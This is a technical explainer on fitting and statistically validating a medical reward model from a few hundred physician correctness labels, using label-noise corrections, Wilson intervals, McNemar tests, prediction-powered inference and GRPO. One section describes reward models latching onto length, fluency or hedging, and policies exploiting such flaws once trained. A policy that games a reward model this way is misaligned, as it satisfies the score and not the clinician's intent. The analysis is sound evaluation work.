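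Three hundred labels are too few to train a medical reward model from scratch, but they are usable if the reward model is built on a pretrained language model. A good language model already gives "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" similar embeddings in similar contexts, and it has learned a great deal about which treatments suit which diseases. The labels are needed only to determine which part of this information matters for the score. *GRAM* (2025) extends the idea to reward models themselves by training them on unlabelled data before labelled preferences.

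Labels on 100 questions cannot supply medical knowledge that the pretrained model lacks. If the model has not learned that combining an ACE inhibitor with an ARB is dangerous, a label of 0 on a response that recommends both teaches it about that response and perhaps a few similar ones, but nothing about the thousands of other dangerous combinations.

The team can put some of the missing knowledge into the input. Yun and colleagues argue that a model needs medical context to learn the reasons behind the labels, so they place retrieved medical documents before the question and the reasoning. They reserve up to three quarters of the input for these documents. Both the fitted model and the judge that labels its training data receive the documents.

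Including a reference answer in the input, where one exists, helps even more. The model then only has to compare two answers, and judge models without any fitting already agreed with human checkers on about 94% to 98% of short answers when doing this. From the 300 labels, the model would mainly have to learn the team's own rule for when two answers are equivalent, such as how broad an answer may be, which is realistic for a set of this size. Without a reference answer, the result will depend mostly on the pretrained model.

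### Learning length, fluency or hedging instead

A label shows that a response is wrong but not what is wrong with it, so the fitted model may use anything that differs between the correct and incorrect responses. In a small set, some of these differences arise by chance. If half of all responses contain a feature unrelated to correctness, such as a numbered list, then in a set of 240 correct and 60 incorrect responses, the share with that feature will differ between the two groups by more than 14 percentage points about one time in twenty. Responses have hundreds of such features, so several will look informative.

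Other shortcuts come from real patterns. A policy may hedge more when a question is hard, in which case hedging predicts errors. The physicians can also introduce patterns, as Bologna and colleagues suspected when short answers received lower correctness ratings. Fluency is a likely shortcut for any reward model that starts out as a language model, because it learned to produce fluent text.

A reward model that relies on such a pattern can do well on new responses from the same policy, because the pattern holds there too, but may fail once training on the reward changes how the policy writes.

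Two quick checks can show whether a reward model relies on surface features instead of medical content. In the first, the team fits a simple model using only length, formatting and the number of hedging words. If this model predicts held-out labels nearly as well as the reward model does, the reward model may have learned little else. In the second, the team introduces medical errors into correct responses without changing their length or tone, for example by replacing weekly methotrexate with daily methotrexate. The reward model's score should fall sharply.

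### How much information 300 labels contain

The 300 labels contain less information than 300 error-free labels on unrelated questions would. Their effective sample size is the number of those error-free labels that would contain the same information.

Label errors reduce it first. Suppose the model is learning whether responses that name a specific drug are correct more often than responses that do not. If a share q of a group is really correct and each label is wrong with probability e, the share labelled correct is

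q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = e + (1 − 2e)q

A real difference in q between the two groups is therefore only 1 − 2e times as large in the labels, while the random scatter stays roughly the same. Because scatter is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, detecting the smaller difference takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. This makes n noisy labels as informative as n(1 − 2e)² clean ones.

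At the error rate of 5.3% that follows from 90% agreement, 300 labels are equivalent to 240 error-free ones. At 12.9%, which follows from the 77.5% agreement on HealthBench, they are equivalent to 165. The team can skip calculating e and multiply the number of labels by Randolph's kappa, which equals (1 − 2e)² under the assumptions behind those estimates and is 0.80 in the running example.

The formula gives slightly too high a number for lopsided sets, because errors also noticeably increase the variance of their labels. With 80% of responses marked correct, the exact calculation gives 206 instead of 240, the same as multiplying 300 by the Cohen's kappa of 0.69. At HealthBench's agreement and prevalence, it gives about 110 instead of 165.

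Having several responses per question reduces the effective sample size again. If the policy misunderstands a question, it may well get all three responses wrong, and the second and third labels then add little. For m responses per question whose labels have a correlation of ρ, the variance of an average is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times as large as it would be for independent labels, so the effective sample size is smaller by the same factor. With three responses and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2. The 240 labels become 120.

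| Label error rate | Unrelated responses (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.5 | Identical labels within a question (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 150 | 100 |
| 5.3% | 240 | 120 | 80 |
| 12.9% | 165 | 83 | 55 |

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, but the team can estimate the actual value from its own labels. It is higher when the questions vary a lot in difficulty, and lower when the policy gives very different responses to the same question.

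These numbers are only a guide because they assume that labeling errors are random. A larger sample doesn't correct a mistake that both physicians make consistently. The formulas also describe averages and differences between groups, which are much simpler than a neural network. They can be used to estimate how many clean labels would be as informative as the 300 noisy ones, but not how accurate a model fitted to 120 clean labels would be.

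The clustering formula also does not apply to every comparison. Sun and colleagues point out that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly to be useful for selection. Selection compares responses to the same question, so three responses to one question can be more informative than three responses to different questions if the three include both right and wrong answers.

In the running example, few questions have responses with mixed labels. Two responses to the same question get different labels with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.16. When three responses have mixed labels, two of the three pairs differ, so the share of questions with mixed labels is 0.16 × 3/2, or 24 of the 100 questions. On the other 76, all three responses have the same label, and the model can fit those labels by learning which questions are easy, without assessing the responses. A model that did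 this would predict many held-out labels correctly but could not help choose between answers to the same question.

### MedGUIDE, a model fitted to 500 expert-scored questions

*MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of decisions in cancer care, is the most direct published case. Language models wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions based on 55 decision trees from US cancer guidelines. Li and colleagues wanted to keep only the good questions but could not pay experts to read them all, so six annotators scored 500 randomly chosen questions from 1 to 5 on five clinical criteria, such as whether the patient's history was plausible and whether the recorded answer was safe and consistent with the guideline.

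Li and colleagues then fitted a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with five scoring layers, one for each criterion. Because the labels were scores and not correct-or-incorrect marks, the researchers minimized the squared difference between predicted and actual scores instead of cross-entropy. After five passes over the data, the model rated the other 15,500 questions. A separate group of general-purpose models scored all the questions on five further criteria, such as clarity. A question stayed in the benchmark if its lowest score was above 2 and its average above 3, and 7,747 questions passed.

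This shows that a team can fit such a model to 500 labels and use it, but it is much weaker evidence that the model's scores are accurate. The only published check on the clinical scores is a mean squared error of 0.28 on validation questions, or a typical error of about half a point. Whether that is good depends on how much the annotators' scores varied, which the paper does not report. If half the scores were 4 and half were 5, always predicting 4.5 would give an error of 0.25, which is lower than the fitted model's. If the scores were spread evenly from 1 to 5, always predicting 3 would give an error of 2.0, which is far worse than 0.28.

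The real spread was probably between these cases, since about half of the questions failed the filter, though some may have failed because of the other five criteria. Li and colleagues also chose the model, learning rate and number of passes by trying many combinations. If they compared the combinations on the same validation questions, 0.28 is somewhat too optimistic.

The paper also reports over 96% agreement on 500 questions that four people reviewed. That check covers the clarity and writing criteria that the general-purpose models scored, but not the fitted clinical scores.

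The annotators' expertise is another weakness. The paper calls them medical experts, but one was a third-year medical student and the other five studied or worked in fields such as stem-cell biology and epidemiology. Each question has only one score per criterion, so nobody can measure agreement between annotators.

Even with better validation, *MedGUIDE* would be only a partial guide for the running example, because its model rates exam questions rather than a policy's answers. Its task was also easier in one respect, because the model rarely had to rate a question on an unfamiliar topic. All 16,000 questions came from the same 55 decision trees, and the 500 labelled questions averaged about nine per tree. A hospital's reward model would have to score answers about diseases that none of its 100 questions mention.

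Buckley and colleagues used the other small medical set in the literature, 93 rubric-scored responses, to improve a model more than four times as large as the one in *MedGUIDE*. Together, the two cases make it plausible that a few hundred labels can improve a strong pretrained model, but neither involved correct-or-incorrect labels.

### Verifiers trained on machine labels

Most medical verifiers are trained on far more data, labelled by language models. Yun and colleagues took about 11,700 examination questions and had a model write 16 chains of reasoning for each. A larger model then marked every step as right or wrong, using the reference answer and retrieved medical documents. The labelled set cost less than $20. At the physicians' pace and pay in Bologna and colleagues' study, the same sum would cover less than an hour of work, enough to label about 12 whole answers.

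Developers with cheap labels can also balance the set by discarding some of them. Yun and colleagues limited the number of correct chains per question to the number of incorrect ones or to two, whichever was higher. A team with 300 labels would lose too much data by discarding 180 correct responses to match its 60 incorrect ones. It can instead give errors more influence on training by counting each incorrect response four times in the loss, but the model's scores then no longer estimate the probability that a physician would accept the response.

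In *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier called Med-TIV on the same data. It searches medical literature, writes a critique and gives a verdict of 1 or 0 on the whole chain. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, rewarding the verifier when its verdict matched the label, instead of minimizing the cross-entropy. They call these labels human-annotated, but Yun and colleagues describe a language model doing the labelling.

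Zhang and colleagues tested the verifiers by having them select among up to 32 answers to each question in MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. Qwen2.5-7B, the policy, got 61.0% right with a single answer and 66.4% with a simple majority vote among its answers. Med-PRM, trained on 111,000 examples, raised accuracy to 70.0%, and Med-TIV, trained on 20,000, raised it to 75.3%.

Med-TIV used more labels than the 20,000 it was trained on. Before training, Zhang and colleagues discarded examples that the verifier got right in all eight attempts or wrong in all eight, and they kept drawing from the larger set until they had 20,000 left. This selection and the literature search probably each account for part of the gain.

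The benefit also depends on the policy. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, a majority vote reached 75.3%, and Med-TIV, an 8-billion-parameter verifier trained with tens of thousands of labels, reached only 76.0%. A team whose policy is already good should therefore compare its reward model with a majority vote, which needs no labels. Free-text answers must be grouped by meaning before the votes can be counted.

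Machine labels cannot replace physicians' labels on open questions. The labelling model can produce thousands of mostly correct labels for examination questions because it has a reliable answer key, but its labels for the treatment questions in the running example would contain its own mistakes. A reasonable compromise is to train first on machine-labelled examination questions and then fit the scoring layer to the physicians' 300 labels.

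### More labels and more questions

Most evidence on how reward models improve with data comes from much larger sets outside medicine. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons between responses did little better than chance, and that larger models did not lower this threshold much. Their labels were preferences, which often depend on small differences in quality. Correctness is usually a clearer distinction, and Buckley and colleagues' gain from 93 responses suggests that the threshold does not apply to every kind of label.

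Sun and colleagues varied the number and quality of labels, using an existing reward model in place of human annotators on general conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared the Bradley-Terry model, which learns from the difference between the scores of two responses, with an ordinary classifier, which scores each response separately, as a reward model for correctness labels does.

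With 5,000 to 40,000 labels, the classifiers outperformed Bradley-Terry models at every size and improved more steadily as labels were added. Their performance also fell less when the share of wrong labels rose from 5% to 38%. Bradley-Terry models were better only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Physicians' labels on long answers may well exceed that error rate, so these results are mildly encouraging for the use of plain correctness labels.

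By the effective sample size formula, 40,000 labels with a 38% error rate are equivalent to about 2,300 clean ones. The formula is only approximate here because the simulated annotators made most of their mistakes on responses of similar quality. But even the noisiest setting in these experiments probably contained many times more information than the 120 effective labels in the running example.

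The variety of questions may matter as much as the number of labels. Duan and colleagues compared two training sets for checking mathematical reasoning. One had 460,000 solutions to 7,500 problems, and the other had one solution to each of 100,000 problems. The model trained on the second set was better at finding the first error in a solution, scoring 0.673 compared with 0.575, although that set had less than a quarter as many solutions.

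Duan and colleagues conclude that diversity of problems matters more than the number of labels, but their comparison can't establish this because the source of the labels also differed. People labelled the first set and a strong reasoning model labelled the second. The paper's text gives different counts for the first set, 369,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The direction of the result still fits the clustering formula, because the sixtieth solution to a problem adds much less than the first solution to a new one.

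In a more controlled test, Sun and colleagues similarly found that comparing responses to different questions produced better reward models than comparing responses to the same question, especially when the responses to one question were alike in quality. Three answers from a hospital's policy model to the same question will often be alike, which is another reason for the team to label more questions.

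In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of question variety. They trained a small policy on 1,000, 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 medical questions and kept total computation the same, so with 1,000 questions the policy saw each one many more times than with 20,000. Its score on the harder part of HealthBench rose with each increase in the number of questions, and most of the gain came between 1,000 and 5,000.

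This curve describes the policy, not the reward model. The same judge, Qwen3-32B, scored the responses throughout and was not trained on the additional questions. Lyu and colleagues also used the benchmark itself to pick the best checkpoint from each training run, which inflates all five results. The finding supports training a policy on many questions, and a fitted reward model makes this possible because the extra questions need no physician labels.

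*ClinAlign* also shows how much physicians added to criteria drafted by a language model. Three physicians stated which of two answers they preferred for each of 7,034 questions, and other physicians then revised the drafted criteria to improve them. The effort took 632 hours and cost about $15,200. Training on the drafts raised the small policy's overall HealthBench score from 40.6% to 46.9%, and training on the revised criteria raised it to 51.0%. The physicians therefore contributed about 4 of the 10 points gained. However, the paper reports a single run of each kind, and HealthBench itself rewards answers that meet physicians' criteria.

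### Getting more out of a small set

If more labels are too expensive, the team can choose more carefully which responses to label. Duan and colleagues put 32 scoring layers on one model and requested labels only where the layers disagreed or gave scores near 0.5. With half the labels, the model matched one trained on the full set of 100,000. This may work less well at the start of a small project, since 50 labels provide little basis for estimating where the model is uncertain.

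Another approach is to generate more training data from the existing labels. *GFRIEND* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) expands small sets of preferences with generated examples and reports results on par with those from large sets. Generated examples can show a reward model the same judgment in different words, which should make it rely less on shortcuts such as answer length, but they can't add a physician's judgment on a question that no physician has seen.

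*MemReward* (2026) spreads labels to similar unlabelled responses. With labels on only 20% of the responses, it trained policies that came close to those trained with all the labels, and did better on some mathematics tests. But randomly flipping half of the predicted labels, which removes all the information in them, lowered the average score by only about one point. The accurate predictions had therefore contributed only about one point, and most of the result must have come from the real labels and the policy's existing ability.

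## Testing a reward model with a few hundred labels

Since a good fit to the training labels is no evidence that a reward model works, the team has to test it on responses that played no part in the fitting. Suppose the team held out all 300 responses in the running example, and the reward model, with a cut-off score, gives these verdicts:

| | Model accepts | Model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
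| Physician: correct | 216 | 24 | 240 |
| Physician: incorrect | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 222 | 78 | 300 |

The model's labels match the physician's on 270 responses, an accuracy of 90%. Its false positive rate and false negative rate are both 10%, so Youden's index is 0.80.

### How precise the results are

The usual 95% margin for a share p of n responses is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It works well for thousands of responses but is too narrow for small sets. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, intervals of this kind contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. When a model makes no errors, the margin shrinks to zero, as if the result were certain. They recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

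(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The formula pulls the estimate slightly towards 50% and keeps some width even when p is 0 or 1.

| Result | Observed | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 270 of 300 | 90% | 86.1% to 92.9% |
| False negative rate, 24 of 240 | 10% | 6.8% to 14.4% |
| False positive rate, 6 of 60 | 10% | 4.7% to 20.1% |
| False positive rate, 2 of 20 | 10% | 2.8% to 30.1% |
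| False positive rate, 0 of 60 | 0% | 0% to 6.0% |

The 300 responses are enough to estimate accuracy to within about 3.5 points. The false positive rate depends only on the 60 incorrect responses, and its interval runs from about 5% to 20%. If the team used 200 responses for fitting and kept 100 for testing, only about 20 of those 100 would be incorrect. The interval would then run from 3% to 30%.

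Accuracy can't make up for this, because a model that accepted every response would still score 80%. Buckley and colleagues saw the same problem when they trained their judge without balancing rare and common scores in the data. On one task, its accuracy hardly changed, but weighted kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51 because the judge gave the most common scores more often.

The sample is even smaller for testing how well the model selects among answers to the same question, because only about 24 of the 100 questions have both correct and incorrect responses. If the model picks a correct answer for 18 of them, the interval is 55% to 88%.

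All these intervals assume independent responses. If the model's errors on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 responses carry only as much information as 150 independent ones, and the interval for accuracy widens to 84% to 94%. The problem is worse when a few questions supply many responses. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026) had three specialists score 175 responses from seven models answering the same 25 questions. They set aside one model's answers as references, and on the remaining 150 responses the best judge's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the physicians' scores. If those 150 responses were independent, the true correlation would probably be between 0.7 and 0.8. If they carried only as much information as 25 independent responses, which is the extreme case, the range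 would be about 0.5 to 0.9. The second-best judge's correlation of 0.73 is well inside both ranges.

### Rare and dangerous errors

If the model accepts none of the 60 incorrect responses, its false positive rate may still be 5%. A model with that rate would get through 60 incorrect responses without accepting any with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. In general, if a test of n responses shows no errors, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n. (The Wilson interval gives a slightly higher limit because it allows for error in both directions.)

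Accepting even 5% of incorrect responses matters because training uses so many responses. One pass of the rubric training described earlier uses 320,000. If the policy were right 80% of the time, 64,000 of them would be incorrect, and the reward model would accept 3,200 of those.

The test is weakest for errors that could harm a patient. If 1% of responses contain a dangerous error, such as daily methotrexate, a random set of 300 has about three. A reward model that misses half of all dangerous errors would still catch all three one time in eight. To show that the model misses fewer than 1%, the team would need to test it on about 300 dangerous responses without a miss, and finding that many would require labeling about 30,000 random responses.

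Small validation studies have the same limit even when agreement is excellent. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) used 100 random items to check whether a judge could tell when a text mentioned a planted misleading hint. A human annotator labelled the items blind and agreed with the judge at a kappa of 0.94. If the two labels were about equally common, that means around three disagreements per 100 labels and a true disagreement rate between 1% and 8%. This is precise enough to compare average rates, as the study did, but not to rule out an error that occurs once in 200 cases. HuatuoGPT-o1's verifier was right on 94.5% of 200 items, which gives a similarly wide interval of 90% to 97%.

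### Adding incorrect responses on purpose

The team can estimate the false positive rate more precisely by seeking out incorrect responses. It can collect answers from a weaker model, insert medical errors into correct answers, or have physicians label responses that an existing judge model flags as doubtful. With 150 incorrect responses instead of 60, an observed rate of 10% has a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 16%.

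Accuracy on such a set no longer describes ordinary use. Suppose a model rejects 5% of correct responses and accepts 30% of incorrect ones. On a test set with equal numbers of both, its accuracy is 82.5%. In use, where 80% of responses are correct, it is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 90%

The share of accepted responses that are wrong also changes, from 24% in the test set to 7% in use. The team therefore has to measure the two error rates separately and combine them using the prevalence it expects.

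This is enough if the added responses are typical of the policy's errors, but responses chosen with a judge are not, because the judge finds obvious errors more easily. Suppose a judge flags 200 of 1,000 responses as doubtful. Physicians label 150 of these and find 100 incorrect, then label 150 of the other 800 and find 10 incorrect. The team now has 110 incorrect responses, about twice as many as they would expect in a random sample of 300.

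If the reward model accepts 10 of the 100 flagged errors and 5 of the 10 unflagged ones, the raw false positive rate is 15/110, or 14%. But each labelled response from the flagged group represents 200/150 = 1.33 responses, and each one from the other group represents 800/150 = 5.33. With these weights the rate is 40/187, or 21%. The ten errors that the judge missed account for most of that figure, so it is also less certain than 110 incorrect responses would suggest. Inserted errors are harder to reweight because nobody knows how often the policy makes each one, so the team should report results on them separately.

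UltraMedical, a large collection of medical training data, includes a reward benchmark. According to the *Supplementary Material for UltraMedical*, GPT-4 first ranked several models' answers to each question. The developers then deliberately chose a mix of about 1,000 answer pairs, some with a large gap in quality, some with a small gap and some of equal length. After one human expert reviewed the pairs, 777 remained. The rest had faulty wording, were too hard to answer, or both. A team that expects similar losses would need to collect about 390 items to end up with 300.

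The final set has 238 easy pairs, 196 hard pairs, 180 pairs of equal length and 163 on which the expert disagreed with GPT-4. A reward model that copied GPT-4's preferences would get 79% right overall but get all 163 disputed pairs wrong. The overall score depends on how many pairs of each kind the developers kept, so the results by group are more informative, though less precise. A score of 70% on the disputed pairs, for example, has a margin of error of about 7 points. The expert could also read GPT-4's explanation before voting, which may have reduced the number of disagreements. Only one expert voted, so it is unknown how many of the 163 pairs another physician would have decided differently.

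### Keeping the test set separate

All responses to a question must go on the same side of the train-test split. In the running example, two responses to the same question have the same label 84% of the time, assuming the correlation of 0.5 used earlier. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a model could predict the label it memorized for the question. It would reach 84% accuracy and reject 60% of the incorrect responses without using their content, but this would not work on new questions. Questions that are reworded versions of each other or concern the same patient must also be kept on the same side.

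The team can test on unseen questions without permanently setting aside 100 labels. It can divide the questions into five groups of 20 and fit the model five times, each time leaving out one group and using the model to score the responses in that group. Every response is then scored by a model that was not fitted to any labels from its question. Because each of these models is fitted to only 240 labels, the results probably slightly underestimate the performance of the final model, which is fitted to all 300.

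Choosing the threshold on the test set also makes the test unreliable. Suppose the team raises the threshold until the model accepts none of the 60 incorrect responses. The measured false positive rate is then zero, as it would be for any model, even one that assigns scores at random. On average, the next incorrect response has a 1 in 61 chance of scoring above that threshold, and the true rate could again be as high as 5%.

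Choosing the best of many versions of a model also inflates its measured accuracy. If 20 reward models are all truly 90% accurate and make independent errors, the best of them will score about 93% on 300 responses. The inflation is smaller in practice because versions of a model share many errors. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) counts even informal changes, such as reading the disagreements and adjusting the prompt, as tuning on the test data, and reports that developers of judge-based tools rarely keep tuning and test data separate. To keep them separate, the team can choose the threshold within each round of the five-group procedure, using only that round's training questions.

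### Correcting for errors in the labels

So far the physician's labels have counted as the truth. If a label is wrong with probability e, whatever the response and the verdict, a correct verdict matches the label with probability 1 − e and an incorrect verdict matches it with probability e. For true accuracy A, the measured accuracy is therefore

A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e = e + (1 − 2e)A

and solving for A gives

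A = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

With the running example's 5.3% error rate, a measured accuracy of 90% becomes (0.900 − 0.053)/0.894, or 94.7%. This matches the estimated accuracy of each physician because the model agrees with one physician exactly as often as the other physician does.

Because the correction divides by 0.894, it widens the interval, from 86.1% to 92.9% before correction to about 90.4% to 98.0% after. The error rate is also an estimate, and varying it alone across its plausible range of 3.4% to 7.2% moves the corrected accuracy between 92.9% and 96.7%. If the two sources of uncertainty are independent, the combined range is roughly 90% to 99%.

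If the error rate were 12.9%, as the agreement on HealthBench implies, a perfect model would score only 87.1% on average. A measured accuracy of 90% would then be corrected to 104%, which is impossible. Sampling error could explain a small excess over 100%, but a large one suggests that the assumed error rate is too high or that the model shares some of the physician's mistakes.

Shared mistakes can make a corrected score less accurate than the uncorrected one and leave a worse model ranked above a better one. In the earlier example of the outdated guideline, the formula raises the perfect model's score from 89.7% to 94.4%. It raises the score of the model that learned the outdated rule from 94.7% to 100%, although that model's true accuracy is 95%.

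Label errors distort the false positive rate even more. If errors are independent and even, as assumed earlier, a perfect model would accept the 13 or so correct responses that the physician rejected, so its false positive rate would appear to be 22%. The model in the running example accepts only 6 of the 60 responses the physician rejected, which would seldom happen by chance if the model were 95% accurate and the assumptions held. Either the model is wrong on some of the same responses as the physician, or the physician wrongly rejected fewer than 13. In both cases, the corrected 94.7% is unreliable.

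Reducing the label errors is safer than correcting for them. If a third physician settles the 30 disputed labels and all errors are independent, the error rate falls to 0.8% and the correction makes little difference. The team should also recheck every response where the model's prediction differs from the settled label. They should add a random sample of responses where the two match, because rechecking only the mismatches can raise the model's score but never lower it.

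### Comparing two reward models

Suppose a second reward model gets 261 of the 300 responses right (87%), compared with 270 (90%) for the first. If the models had been tested on separate sets of this size, the 3-point difference would have a margin of error of about 5 points. But both were tested on the same responses, so the team can compare them using only the responses that exactly one model got right.

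McNemar's test compares the number of responses that only the first model gets right, b, with the number that only the second gets right, c. If the models are equally good, each of these responses is equally likely to fall in either group. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, where n is the total number of responses.

| Only the first model is right | Only the second model is right | Difference | 95% interval | p-value |
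|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3 points | 0.7 to 5.3 | 0.006 |
| 21 | 12 | 3 points | −0.8 to 6.8 | about 0.12 |

Both rows have the same accuracies, but only the first is good evidence of a difference. If a team publishes the accuracies without the two counts, readers cannot judge the comparison.

The p-values come from the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. The intervals use Bonett and Price's method, which adds one response to each kind of split before calculating the difference. Arawjo recommends both for small sets. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for paired comparisons instead, but in Arawjo's later simulations the Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage and ran much faster.

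The smallest difference that a test detects four times in five is approximately

2.8 × √(d/n)

where d is the share of responses on which the models' verdicts differ. With 300 responses, this is about 5 points if the models differ on 10% of them and 7 points if they differ on 20%. If the errors are correlated within questions, the detectable difference grows, by a factor of up to 1.7 when there are three responses per question. A team that is choosing between two thresholds or two training runs will usually have a smaller difference than this to find. If the test can't separate the two, it is reasonable to choose the cheaper or simpler one.

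*Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is large enough for finer comparisons. It has 1,026 cases, each with a medical image, a question and two answers, and three general practitioners chose the better answer by majority vote. The best of 32 models, OpenAI's o1, agreed with their choice 68.9% of the time (guessing would give 50%), followed by Qwen2-VL-72B at 65.3%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points. The 3.6-point difference between them would have a margin of about 4 points if the models had judged separate cases.

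The paper also reports two attempts to improve a small model with training data that did not overlap with the benchmark. One method raised its score from 52.2% to 57.5%, and the other raised it to 54.9%. The first gain, about 54 cases, would be statistically significant under McNemar's test if the old and new models gave different verdicts on fewer than about 770 cases, which is very likely. The second, 28 cases, would be significant only if they differed on fewer than about 200. Ding and colleagues call both improvements substantial, but the second may well be due to chance.

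Results for single organs are much less certain. The paper lists 80 cases with heart images, but one model's score of 76.00% is impossible with 80 cases because it would mean 60.8 correct verdicts. The score is possible with 50 cases, which would give a confidence interval of 63% to 86%. The confidence intervals for different organs overlap so much that we can't tell from this set which organs are harder to judge.

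The check on the labels is also weak. Ding and colleagues report that for 84 uncertain cases, at least two of the three practitioners agreed on every answer, but this is guaranteed when three people choose between two options. Their finding that all three agreed on most of the six criteria is more useful.

### Combining expert labels with machine verdicts

After testing the reward model, the team may want to use it to measure how often the policy is right. Suppose the reward model accepts 76% of 10,000 new responses. With that many responses, the sampling margin of error is under one percentage point, but the figure is biased because the reward model makes mistakes. On the 300 labelled responses, it accepted 74% while the physician accepted 80%.

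Prediction-powered inference uses the labelled responses to measure this bias and subtracts it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that the resulting intervals are valid without any assumptions about how the machine works. For a share of correct responses, the estimate is

machine's rate on new responses − (machine's rate on labelled responses − physician's rate on labelled responses)

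which is 76% − (74% − 80%) = 82%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the bias, which the team has measured on only 300 responses. If the machine usually agrees with the physician, the differences between them vary little and the estimate is precise.

*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight λ between 0 and 1 for the machine verdicts:

physician's rate + λ × (machine's rate on new responses − machine's rate on labelled responses)

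Setting λ = 0 removes the effect of the machine verdicts, and setting λ = 1 gives the original formula. The method uses the data to set λ so that the interval is as narrow as possible.

An older approach, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from the study of disease prevalence. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to judge models. It calculates

(machine's rate on new responses − false positive rate) / J

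which becomes the label-error correction above if both error rates equal e. For the running example, treating the responses as independent, the methods give:

| Method | Share of responses correct | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Machine verdicts alone | 76.0% | ±0.8 points, but biased |
| Expert labels alone | 80.0% | ±4.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 82.5% | ±4.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 82.0% | ±3.6 points |
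| PPI++ with λ = 0.65 | 81.3% | ±3.1 points |

The ranking agrees with the theory in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. They also show that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be for correct-or-incorrect labels without further assumptions.

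The gain depends on the squared correlation ρ² between the machine's verdicts and the expert's labels. According to Arawjo, m expert labels out of N responses in total are worth

m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

labels. In the running example ρ² is 0.53, so 300 labels are worth about 620. Even with unlimited machine verdicts they would be worth no more than about 640, so a better machine helps more than additional verdicts. Arawjo's simulations put the gain at about 1.5 times the labels when ρ² is 0.4 and found almost none at 0.2. Arawjo advises at least 30 expert labels per condition.

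The correction is still needed when a judge agrees closely with human labels. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a biased judge had a kappa of 0.81 with human labels. Tests on its uncorrected verdicts showed a difference between two equally good systems 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

The labelled responses must be a random sample of those the reward model judges, and the team must not have used them to fit or tune it. A test set with extra incorrect responses therefore needs the weights described above. Rogan–Gladen can use such a set without weights, since it needs only the two error rates, but those rates must also hold for the new responses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that estimates can be badly wrong when a team measures a judge's error rates on one model's answers and applies them to another's. On biology questions from a general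 benchmark, one judge had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. In one comparison from the case study, using shared error rates made the better model appear worse, with an interval that excluded zero. Even when the error rates hold, a low J makes the Rogan–Gladen estimate imprecise, because its variance grows as 1/J².

Prediction-powered inference can also give a more precise estimate of the reward model's accuracy. A separate judge marks thousands of further responses, and the team records how often the reward model agrees with it. The team then uses the 300 expert labels to correct for the judge's mistakes. If the reward model is right 90% of the time and the judge 95%, with independent errors, the estimate is about as precise as one from 730 expert labels alone. The gain is smaller if the two models make the same mistakes, but the expert labels still remove the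 bias.

All of these methods treat the expert labels as the truth, so none of them removes errors in the labels. If the physician's errors are independent and occur at a rate of 5.3% for both correct and incorrect responses, about 84% of the responses in the running example are correct, not the 80% implied by the labels. More machine verdicts would only make the estimate of that 80% more precise.

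## What reward errors do to the model being trained

Testing a reward model measures its false positive and false negative rates. The harm these errors do to the policy depends on how training uses the scores and on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern the policy can learn.

### Comparing responses to the same question

Most of the training experiments in this section use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

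1. The policy writes several responses to one question, typically 8 to 32.
2. The reward model or verifier scores each response.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives each response an advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

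For response i with score rᵢ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the reward model accepts six of eight responses. The average score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted response has an advantage of 0.58 and each rejected one −1.73. If it accepts all eight, or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. In the running example, only about 24 of the 100 questions have both correct and incorrect responses among their three, so even with a perfect reward model the policy could learn from only those 24. Larger groups more often contain both correct and incorrect responses.

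### Random errors slow learning

Suppose the reward model errs at random, so that its chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct. A correct response then scores 1 with probability 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false negative rate. An incorrect response scores 1 with probability FPR, the false positive rate. The difference between their average scores is

(1 − FNR) − FPR = J

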